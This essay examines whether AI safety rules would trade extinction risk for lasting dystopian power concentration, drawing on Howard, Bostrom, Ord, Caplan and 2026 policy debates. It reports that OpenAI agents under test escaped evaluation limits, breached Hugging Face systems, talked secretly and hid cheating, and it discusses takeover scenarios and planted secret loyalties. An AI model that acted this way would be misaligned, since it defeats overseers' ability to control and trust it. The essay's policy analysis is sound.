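# Existential risk, dystopia risk and whether AI safety rules concentrate power

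## The argument that AI safety measures could lead to dystopia

Researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed measures to stop advanced artificial intelligence from destroying humanity or escaping human control. The stronger measures would limit who may build or use the most capable systems. Critics argue that these limits could lead to a different catastrophe, because they leave a uniquely powerful technology with a few companies or officials, who could use it to rule everyone else permanently.

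X-risk is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to humanity permanently losing control to AI systems. D-risk, or dystopia risk, is the risk that humanity survives but lives under lasting oppressive rule by a few people or institutions.

The objection took shape in 2023. In May, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Six weeks later, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) used that argument against a white paper that had considered licensing the most advanced models. Howard's essay is still the fullest statement of the case. The dispute sharpened in 2026, when a deliberate slowdown came under serious consideration. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics'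 fear that a slowdown among the largest developers would consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to slow the field down. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled by then, but the Democrats, whose leaders had called for a bill, were about to take control of both houses of Congress.

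### Frontier models and what can go wrong with them

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard attacked, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead define frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" because many of their proposed safeguards would apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They also admit that the definition is too loose for a statute.

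Most frontier AI companies keep their models' weights private and sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface, which lets them refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. This lowers users' costs and lets them adapt the model without depending on the supplier. But the developer loses control over what they do with it, and Asawa and Gonzalez point out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that nobody has found a way to enforce safeguards on weights after a broad release. Weights can also leak. Anderljung and colleagues recount that when Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMa model on application in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week. A Mozilla report of September 2026, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation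 has a conflict-of-interest problem*, estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

People who fear X-risk mostly worry about two routes to disaster. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the known nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier. Turning such a molecule into a weapon takes further steps, and the system was a specialised tool rather than a frontier model. People worry that a frontier model, as a general assistant, could guide someone without training through those remaining steps, perhaps with a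 contagious pathogen instead of a chemical.

The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer stop. In a small-scale example from July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that the agents (models that carry out actions on computers as well as answering questions) communicated secretly over message boards, violated instructions and covered up cheating. The article also says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may well be right, but loss of control depends on what people intended and could stop, whether or not the software wanted anything. The example is small-scale because the attack ended.

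### Who gains the power to say no

Proposed safety measures range from rules that leave every decision with the developer to outright prohibition. The critics' argument depends on who can refuse permission for a model under each measure, and whom they can refuse.

Disclosure rules are the weakest. A developer must publish its safety plans, report incidents or describe its models, and may then proceed as it likes. Under pure disclosure rules, officials can punish a company for concealing a danger, but they cannot hold a model back because of what the company reveals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in Congress, consists mainly of disclosure duties. Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, lists public safety frameworks, model reports, reports on the risks of internal use and incident reports among its contents. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*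 that disclosure rules and export controls on chips were the main aim of many safety advocates until mid-2026, and calls them insufficient.

Audits bring in an outside examiner, and Amodei's November essay goes as far as proposing evaluators who work inside the companies with access like that of employees. An auditor learns a great deal, and a bad report can embarrass a company, but an auditor's objection is binding only where the law attaches a consequence to it. Under voluntary arrangements, the company can refuse the auditor. Asawa and Gonzalez complain that private labs decide who gets to test, when, on what, and how much the public hears about it.

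The power to block a model passes to the state once an authority can act on auditors' findings. Anderljung and colleagues describe a supervisor that fines developers after they break safety standards and, in egregious cases, shuts them out of the market. Under licensing, a developer needs permission in advance. A licence could be required to release a model widely, as drug companies need approval to sell a drug, or even to train a model in the first place. Licensing at the development stage is rarer in other industries, though the United States requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft. Anderljung and colleagues defend licensing training because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities and thought them excessive for the systems of 2023.

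Amodei outlines rules that come close to licensing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of his essay, reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests. The state could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors.

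Governments can restrict AI development by controlling the hardware needed to train models. According to the same Greek report, Amodei asked Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. Such export controls let a government restrict foreigners without restricting its own citizens. A stricter scheme would build monitoring into the chips so that governments could check who was training what. Howard argues that every chipmaker would have to take part, since buyers would otherwise switch to one that did not, and that real enforcement would have to cover personal computers, because people can pool them over the internet to train a model. Yonadav Shavit, whose work on such mechanisms Howard discusses, regards policing citizens' own computers as ethically unacceptable, but Howard argues that the scheme fails without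 it. Whoever ran the scheme would also have some control over a great deal of computing unrelated to dangerous AI.

A ban is at the far end of the range of safety measures. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until Congress adopts comprehensive rules. Congress would impose the same prohibition on everyone, with no board granting permits. An official would still have to judge whether the ban covers a given system, and an American statute does not bind other governments. Amodei opposes even a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

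Companies also restrict access to AI when no law requires it, as in a restricted release, where a developer gives a model only to selected users. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to such restrictions as much as to anything a regulator might do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade the model's answers when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after protests, but Konwinski was troubled that the company had assumed it was entitled to make the decision.

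### The argument in four premises

Howard argues that no one can guarantee that the owner of a general-purpose model will never do harm with it, just as no one can guarantee this for a computer. A rule that demands such a guarantee would therefore keep the weights from the public and leave it with a filtered service. People inside a few companies would keep the unfiltered version and use it to extend their lead by building better models faster than outsiders could, while a licensing board would decide who may join them. Howard warns that the effects "may turn out to be impossible to undo".

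Howard's argument applies only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls, he writes, the rules would at worst be unnecessary and perhaps protect some incumbents, which would be a shame but bearable. He therefore grants his opponents' assumption about how powerful AI may become but disputes their conclusion.

Other critics worry about power concentrating in government. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes how the US executive can penalise AI companies without a specific statute to bind it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears that control of frontier AI will drift to the intelligence community or to capricious political appointees. Supporters of regulation also acknowledge the danger. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents and say that its designers should actively combat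 this. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to restrict access to the most dangerous models, count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction.

People who make this argument often add that the big labs warn of danger because cheap open-weight rivals threaten their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety views are genuinely held but that commercial considerations play a large part. The labs' motives are relevant to whose advice a legislator should trust, but not to the argument itself, because safety rules could concentrate power or fail to, whatever the motives behind them.

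Stripped of these differences, the argument has four premises:

1. A few actors who control advanced AI could make their power permanent.
2. Strong measures against X-risk give a few actors such control.
3. Those actors would hold more of it than they would without the measures.
4. The added D-risk outweighs the X-risk that the measures remove.

Legislators should reject or redesign a measure if all four hold for it, but the argument against the measure fails if any one of them does not.

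The first premise is about permanence. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the outcome as "enduring and severe global disempowerment of the majority of people", so a regime with powerful AI that collapsed after forty years would be terrible but would not fit the premise. Whether the second premise is true depends on the safety measure. It looks false for a rule that only requires publishing safety plans, and it could also be false for a licensing rule if several bodies that check each other shared the power to grant licences.

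To establish the third premise, a critic must show that a safety rule would leave power more concentrated than it would be otherwise, and some rules could conceivably reduce concentration. A handful of companies may dominate advanced AI even without safety rules. Konwinski himself notes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, expects personal AI agents to entrench the technology giants because those companies bundle the agents with products such as Android and Office.

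Even a reader who accepts all of this still has to compare two quantities. Some invented figures make the point. Say that without a measure X-risk stands at 10% and D-risk at 2%, and that the measure brings X-risk down to 4% while pushing D-risk up to 5%. The first three premises can all be true in this example. Yet the chance of ending in one catastrophe or the other (treating them as mutually exclusive) has fallen from 12% to 9%, and the fourth premise is false unless a lasting dystopia is more than twice as bad as the outcomes that make up X-risk. In general it holds when

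*w* × (D-risk added) > (X-risk removed),

where *w* is how bad the dystopia is relative to those outcomes. Now let the measure work poorly and bring X-risk down only to 9%, with the same effect on D-risk. The critic then wins even if dystopia is only half as bad. Nothing in the first three premises settles which example is closer to the truth.

The conclusion includes redesign as well as rejection because the leading critics still want some rules. Howard favours regulating high-risk uses of AI and requiring disclosure. Asawa and Gonzalez want well-funded public-interest institutions that would work at the frontier and share knowledge without always releasing the model weights. Leicht would divide control between civilian agencies and the intelligence services, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties.

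## Existential risk and dystopia risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

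The word "permanently" excludes temporary dystopias. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but he classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He accepts that it could still be terminal for the groups it persecuted. He counts two kinds of never-ending regime as existential disasters. One is a world government that permanently stops technological progress and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, rather as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The other begins when a few people control the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, choose its goals and use it to set up a repressive global regime. Twenty-one years before Howard's essay, Bostrom had therefore described the outcome that Howard fears, in the same list as asteroid strikes and engineered plagues.

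Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets stuck in. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and an unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia civilisation survives, but in a terrible form "with little or no value". He distinguishes three kinds of dystopia by how many of the people involved want it:

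- In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants the system but nobody can escape it alone. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system and obeys out of fear of the others.
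- In a *desired* dystopia, most people want the system although it lacks something essential. People might hand everything over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, for example, so that a busy and advanced civilisation contains nobody whose life can go well or badly.

Only enforced dystopias fit D-risk well, because the other two kinds need no oppressors.

Under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, a permanent dystopia is an existential catastrophe. If a safety rule removed a 5% chance of extinction but created a 5% chance of permanent world tyranny, both would have to say that existential risk had stayed the same. A critic who wants to say that the rule trades one risk for another needs a narrower term for the risk it removes. "X-risk" is suitable because it excludes tyranny by humans.

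Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the broad definition measures catastrophe by lost value, and that the values come from utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethics that most people do not share. This objection is especially relevant to dystopia, because a peaceful farming world that never developed further would have lost most of its potential in Bostrom's sense, yet a reader could reasonably refuse to rank it beside a police state. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the threshold too high and treats mass suffering that humanity survives as a lesser matter. He does treat regimes that end this way, but he puts permanent ones in the gravest class.

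### Where the labels come from

Writers on AI often shorten "existential risk" to "x-risk" and keep the broad meaning. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, for instance, lists AI-enabled dystopia as one source of x-risk, separately from AI systems that seek power for themselves. The paired labels "X-risk" and "D-risk" are informal, with no known founding paper or agreed definitions, so anyone citing an estimate has to check what it covers. If a forecaster puts x-risk from AI at 10% in the broad sense and a critic adds 3% for dystopia, the critic has counted dystopia twice.

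Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, built his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* around the contrast between catastrophe and dystopia. His publisher, Penguin, summarises the book's question as whether we can find a narrow path between the two. The risk is catastrophe if AI and synthetic biology spread to everyone without checks, and dystopia if governments adopt overbearing surveillance to prevent that. Suleyman thinks the chance of avoiding both shrinks as the technology gets cheaper, more powerful and more widespread.

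Unlike the split between X-risk and D-risk, his version ties each disaster to a cause, either openness or control. A superintelligence that escaped from a closely guarded laboratory would not fit, because openness would have played no part in it. His disasters also do not have to be permanent. But he already raises the critics' main worry, that protecting people from one disaster could cause the other.

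### Three ways to draw the line

One way to separate X-risk from D-risk is by outcome, with X-risk covering extinction and D-risk covering bad futures in which people survive. Other ways are by whether AI systems or people rule, or by whether the disaster is permanent. Four cases, all worldwide in scale, show how well these tests work.

| Case | Does humanity survive? | Who rules? | Is it permanent? |
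|---|---|---|---|
| A dictatorship that falls after fifty years | Yes | People | No |
| A comfortable world run by five companies | Yes | People | Only if nobody can ever remove the companies |
| A kind AI guardian that nobody can remove | Yes | An AI system | Yes |
| A gradual loss of human influence with no coup | Yes, at least at first | Unclear | Yes, once people cannot win their influence back |

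Humanity survives in all four cases, so classifying them by outcome would make them all D-risks. That would group the dictator with the AI guardian, even though keeping AI in a few hands might make the dictator more likely and the guardian less likely. Classifying by permanence doesn't work either. If X-risk covered every irreversible disaster and D-risk covered only tyrannies that end, the permanent tyranny that critics fear would count as X-risk, and their argument would make no sense.

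Distinguishing existential risk from dystopia risk by who rules suits the argument best, with two additions. Extinction must count as an existential risk even when people cause it with a biological weapon and nobody rules afterwards. An outcome must also be permanent to count as either risk.

On this approach, the fifty-year dictatorship counts as neither X-risk nor D-risk. But in its tenth year nobody could know that it would fall in its fiftieth, and a legislator choosing rules today knows even less. Bostrom judges risk by what people can know at the time. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he counts this as an existential risk even though it later turned out to be physically impossible. D-risk is likewise the chance that a dictatorship arises multiplied by the chance that, once it arises, it lasts for good.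 If those chances are 10% and 20%, D-risk is 2%. The remaining 8% is the chance of a dictatorship that eventually ends. Such a dictatorship could still ruin the lives of two or three generations, but a comparison of X-risk with D-risk leaves it out.

Whether the world of five companies is a dystopia depends on what counts as oppression. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a similar fictional scenario. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. The council's AI systems all run on technology from one company, Apex, and subtly favour it. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Only people with connections can use the most advanced AI. Everyone else has weaker consumer versions,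 which argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, and the executives could seize power outright but have no need to.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects any future in which AI or a small group of unelected humans controls humanity, even if people are materially well off. Such a rich society probably wouldn't meet Ord's definition, though, which requires that it have little or no value. A better test may be whether people could take the companies' power away. If voters could break the companies up, the world only has an oligopoly, but if the companies could always stop them, by force or by shaping what everyone believes, their rule is oppressive even if nobody complains.

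The AI guardian counts as X-risk because humanity has permanently lost control to an AI system, but it might not be an existential catastrophe. If people lived long, rich lives under the guardian and pursued whatever projects they liked, humanity might realise most of its potential, unless governing ourselves is a large part of that potential. So besides leaving out human dictators, X-risk differs from existential risk by including an outcome that some people would welcome. Barak would not welcome it, and one good reason for his view is that nobody could correct the guardian if its idea of kindness were mistaken.

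A gradual loss of human influence, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, is the hardest case to classify. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. 80,000 Hours points out that happier and healthier citizens do more productive work, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a selfish government has reasons to look after them. Those reasons weaken if AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the tax. Firms that leave decisions to AI may also outcompete firms that wait for human approval. These losses of influence can reinforce each other, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and changes in politics and culture can favour further automation. Each step may look sensible to the people taking it, and nobody seizes power, but people might eventually be unable to regain their influence.

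It is hard to tell who rules at the end of such a process. Executives and ministers might still sign every decision but approve whatever their AI systems recommend, because anyone who refused would fall behind a rival. If they could still change course, a few people hold the power and the case belongs under D-risk; otherwise it belongs under X-risk. They might not know whether they could change course until they tried.

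### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts catastrophes by how they happen. In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her main illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone, without malice, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain material for paperclips.

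The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. The disruptions come from problems that people usually class as AI ethics, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses. None of them would be existential alone. Kasirzadeh compares the process to slowly boiling a frog, and thinks the hypothesis could reconcile researchers who worry about extinction with those who worry about the social harms of AI.

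Her distinction is independent of the split between X-risk and D-risk, because both sudden and gradual change can lead to either outcome. Someone who controlled enough military AI could establish a dictatorship in a day, while the executives in the story about Apex take years to gain power. Extinction could also come suddenly or after a long decline. A critic of safety rules therefore cannot assume that X-risk means a sudden explosion of machine intelligence and that D-risk means slow political decay.

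Gradual disempowerment is closer to what Bostrom calls a whimper than to the accumulative hypothesis, since it needs neither a trigger nor a collapse, and the economy might be booming throughout. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses the things we value. Bostrom suspected that the only feasible protection might be to stop the process from starting. Ord uses the term "existential catastrophe" more strictly. Kasirzadeh quotes him as reserving it for a single decisive event, which would exclude a series of events that are disastrous only in combination.

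How an existential catastrophe would come about affects what a safety rule can do to prevent it. An inspector who tests a model before its release might discover that it can help someone make a biological weapon. But the inspector would probably find nothing wrong with any of the thousand ordinary products that together make human workers and voters dispensable. Kasirzadeh therefore wants us to fundamentally rethink how we govern existential risk from AI, with more attention to how separate harms interact.

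### Five worlds of AI

In an earlier post, *Five Worlds of AI*, Barak and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered how the right regulation depends on which disaster is expected. They describe five extreme scenarios, assign no probabilities to them, and accept that the future could be a mixture.

In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI disappoints people much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI matters as much as the industrial revolution but remains a tool, and on the whole it does a great deal of good. AI-Dystopia has much the same technology with far worse results. Governments and companies watch people more closely, a tiny elite gets rich while others lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on humans who might refuse an order. In the other two worlds, AI systems improve themselves and no longer need humanity. In Singularia, they treat us as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse,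 they are hostile or indifferent to us, and we go extinct.

Aaronson and Barak would regulate these worlds very differently. To keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia, they favour antitrust and open-science rules that stop a few corporations or governments from concentrating power. Regulators would therefore do more to democratise AI than to restrict it, though Aaronson and Barak would still allow trials before mass deployment, as with drugs, and some delays to public releases. If Paperclipalypse is coming, they think ordinary regulation might delay it by a few years at most and only something like a worldwide shutdown under military enforcement could prevent it. They take this as a reason to concentrate on the other scenarios. Singularia would need no regulation, except perhaps to speed it up. They therefore count a kind AI guardian as a happy ending, but by 2026 Barak was rejecting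 rule by AI even if people lived comfortably under it.

One commenter on the post suggested that people who worry about AI fall into two camps that cannot agree on anything, because one is arguing about whether we will get Futurama or AI-Dystopia and the other about whether we will get Singularia or Paperclipalypse. This plausibly explains why some people see a restriction on AI as a defence against extinction and others see it as a gift to a few large companies.

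But none of the five worlds contains a superintelligence that obeys a small group of people, which is the possibility that matters most to Howard's argument and one Bostrom had described in 2002. In AI-Dystopia, AI is only about as important as earlier technological revolutions. In the worlds with much more powerful AI, the AI systems act on their own. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, considers what could happen if researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its operators want. The operators could then do without most other people, and their states could become more stable and more totalitarian than any before. In such a world, it would be dangerous to let anyone have the technology and also dangerous to leave it with a few people, so Aaronson and Barak's separate prescriptions would conflict.

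### For and against the split

The split is useful because it makes this kind of conflict visible. Barak places responses to AI on a scale from controlling access to distributing AI widely, and he puts transparency about how governments and AI labs use it at the distribution end. He expects neither extreme to work well and wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. A legislator with a single heading called "existential risk" can easily list the extinctions that a restriction might prevent and forget the tyrannies that it might make possible. A second heading for dystopia risk would make that omission obvious.

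Opponents of the split can reply that the two risks have the same causes. According to 80,000 Hours, some of the dynamics that would let misaligned AI seize power would also let the humans who control AI do so. If one developer automates its own research and pulls far ahead, its models could overpower the world on their own initiative or on the chief executive's orders. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI goes rogue. A dictator who relied on AI to police the population might also lose control of it, turning D-risk into X-risk.

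Because X-risk and D-risk share some causes, some safety measures might reduce both. 80,000 Hours worries about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to behave as intended but covertly serves a person or small group. An auditor looking for hidden goals in a model could find a loyalty that an executive had planted or a goal that had emerged by accident in training. Better security inside AI companies would make models harder to tamper with and harder to steal. A safety measure therefore need not reduce one risk at the expense of the other. The distinction is still useful when the two risks share a cause, just as doctors have good reasons to diagnose heart disease and lung cancer separately even though smoking causes both.

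The split also leaves out some disasters. Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely result is a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single event or cause. Neither a small group nor an AI rules Scott Alexander's society of electric shocks, so it would not count as X-risk or D-risk, however long it lasted.

Finally, reserving the word "existential" for extinction and AI takeover could lead people to assume that a permanent tyranny would be less serious. Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's implies this, and the choice of label doesn't determine how bad each outcome would be. But the broad definition has not brought dystopia much attention either. More than two decades after Bostrom included dystopia in his definition, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk that AI will concentrate power, although it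 ranks this risk among the world's most pressing problems.

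## Lock-in and what would make the power of a few permanent

The critics' first premise is that a few actors who control advanced AI could make their power permanent. People debating this premise often move from the worry that a few companies dominate AI to the worry that a few people will rule forever, which confuses three different things. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of an industry's sales or capacity. Concentration of power is the degree to which a few people or bodies can impose decisions on everyone else without effective checks. Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to reverse.

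An industry can be concentrated without giving anyone this kind of power. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners, yet Boeing could not stop aviation authorities from grounding its 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Power can also be concentrated without lock-in. Stalin could have almost anyone in the Soviet Union shot, but within a few years of his death his successor had denounced him and freed most of his slave labourers.

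Lock-in can also happen without a single ruler. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, suggests in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that if defending territory stayed far easier than conquering it, the initial division of territory could persist indefinitely.

A critic who shows that a safety rule favours large AI companies has therefore shown only market concentration. To support the premise, the critic must also explain how those companies, or whoever controls them, could override governments and voters, and why nobody could reverse this later.

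### What counts as lock-in

The best definition of lock-in that MacAskill knows comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can.) The paper says that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, while a dictator with total control could change course at any time and might simply never want to.

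Lock-in covers far more than tyranny. If either the United States or China became the dominant world power by building superintelligence, its government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country won could still shape everything that came later. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Lasting liberal institutions would also narrow the range of futures, so his estimate doesn't mean a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship.

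A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, is also easy to confuse with lock-in. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world government that could overrule every country, even though its voters could keep changing its aims. According to *What is lock-in?*, a collection of definitions, Riedel says that an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time.

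### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines how long extreme oppression can last in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argues that totalitarian governments need terror because they try to remake human nature and people do not want to change. He writes that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. He says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long, and he asks whether this was inherent to totalitarianism or an accident.

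Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. He had faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan sees every reason to think a more cautious Hitler would have stayed dictator for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened because of who came next. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people. In China, Deng Xiaoping took over after a brief struggle, in effect privatised farming and moved towards a market economy. In Moscow, the party leaders who removed Khrushchev grew old without finding reliable successors from the Stalin years. They appointed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, his moderate reforms snowballed, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the end of 1991.

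Caplan concludes that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Hunger and poverty did not bring these governments down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and the reforms started when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have prevented the Soviet collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job. But the history is weak evidence for any general law, because the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that he counts it as basically one data point.

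Popular revolt and defection by soldiers and officials have also ended tyrannies. A ruler needs many thousands of people to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. Revolt and defection often happen together, because a crowd can rarely beat an army willing to shoot. In Romania in December 1989, troops fired on protesters for several days. Then the army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital within hours.

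Foreign countries can weaken a regime without invading it. News leaked into the communist states that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and senior officials, who were the most likely to travel, saw the difference for themselves and lost faith. A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from the rest of the world and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. Merely authoritarian governments, which do not try to remake their citizens, face a much weaker version of it because many of them can offer reasonable prosperity. He notes that authoritarianism has been quite durable, which matters here because D-risk requires lasting oppression but not a programme to transform human nature.

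### Caplan's warning about world government

A regime that ruled the entire world would escape the dilemma. Its officials would have no evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that endanger the regime. A few totalitarian states that divided the world, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable, although one might break up and produce a freer country that made the rest look bad.

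Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. He writes that the European Union has taken western and central Europe perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest, and that other regions might copy it and later merge. Fear of shared dangers could speed this up. For example, countries might first create a powerful global environmental agency, then find it running much of their domestic policy. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a democratic one could itself become totalitarian, leaving no free countries as a safety valve.

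Caplan concludes that there may be a trade-off between preventing totalitarianism and preventing other global catastrophes, because people who believe that humanity faces a grave danger will accept great sacrifices and great concentrations of authority. In his "particularly scary scenario", exaggerated fears of doom lead to world government, which then becomes the real catastrophe. He repeated the warning on the blog Econlib in 2008, calling totalitarianism the greater threat. Critics of AI safety rules made a similar argument fifteen years later.

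Caplan concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. But he argues that people have often overestimated how intolerable their problems were. He says that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century frequently grew rich, while those that waged total war on it frequently starved. The comparison is weaker for extinction because, unlike a mistaken poverty policy, extinction can't be reversed.

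He also offers numbers for the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
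| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He admits that these figures involve guesswork, and they are hard to reconcile. If a single world country would bring a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism and the overall chance is 5%, the chance of a single world country is at most 20%. Yet he also writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. The figures are consistent only if he expects most world governments to leave separate countries in place. The 0.1% figure is also partly a matter of definition, because a world government can hardly exist while the number of independent countries stays the same.

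The 5% is also not an estimate of D-risk from AI. A regime could last 1,000 years and still fall, a permanent oligarchy need not be totalitarian, and he does not mention AI in any of his conditions. His argument is also about political unification. A national licensing board for AI models would not bring that about, though a worldwide system for monitoring chips would come closer to what he fears.

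Caplan argues that totalitarianism is worse than it initially appears because it might also make other catastrophes more likely. People who live under it are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such regimes can be very effective once their leaders take a goal seriously, as when Stalin's Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons remarkably quickly.

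### How AI could remove the checks

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a regime last longer, although automated surveillance is the most familiar way AI could help a dictator. The later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Secret sceptics inside the party were the ones who endangered it, and he thinks a future regime might find such people with brain scans or genetic tests. An AI system that read everything an official had ever written would be cheaper, but it might classify officials who were only bored as disloyal.

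Automated enforcement would also let a ruler use force when soldiers and police officers refuse to shoot. Armed drones already exist, but armies still need people to supply, repair and direct them. Mutiny would remain a danger until the ruler had automated most of that work too.

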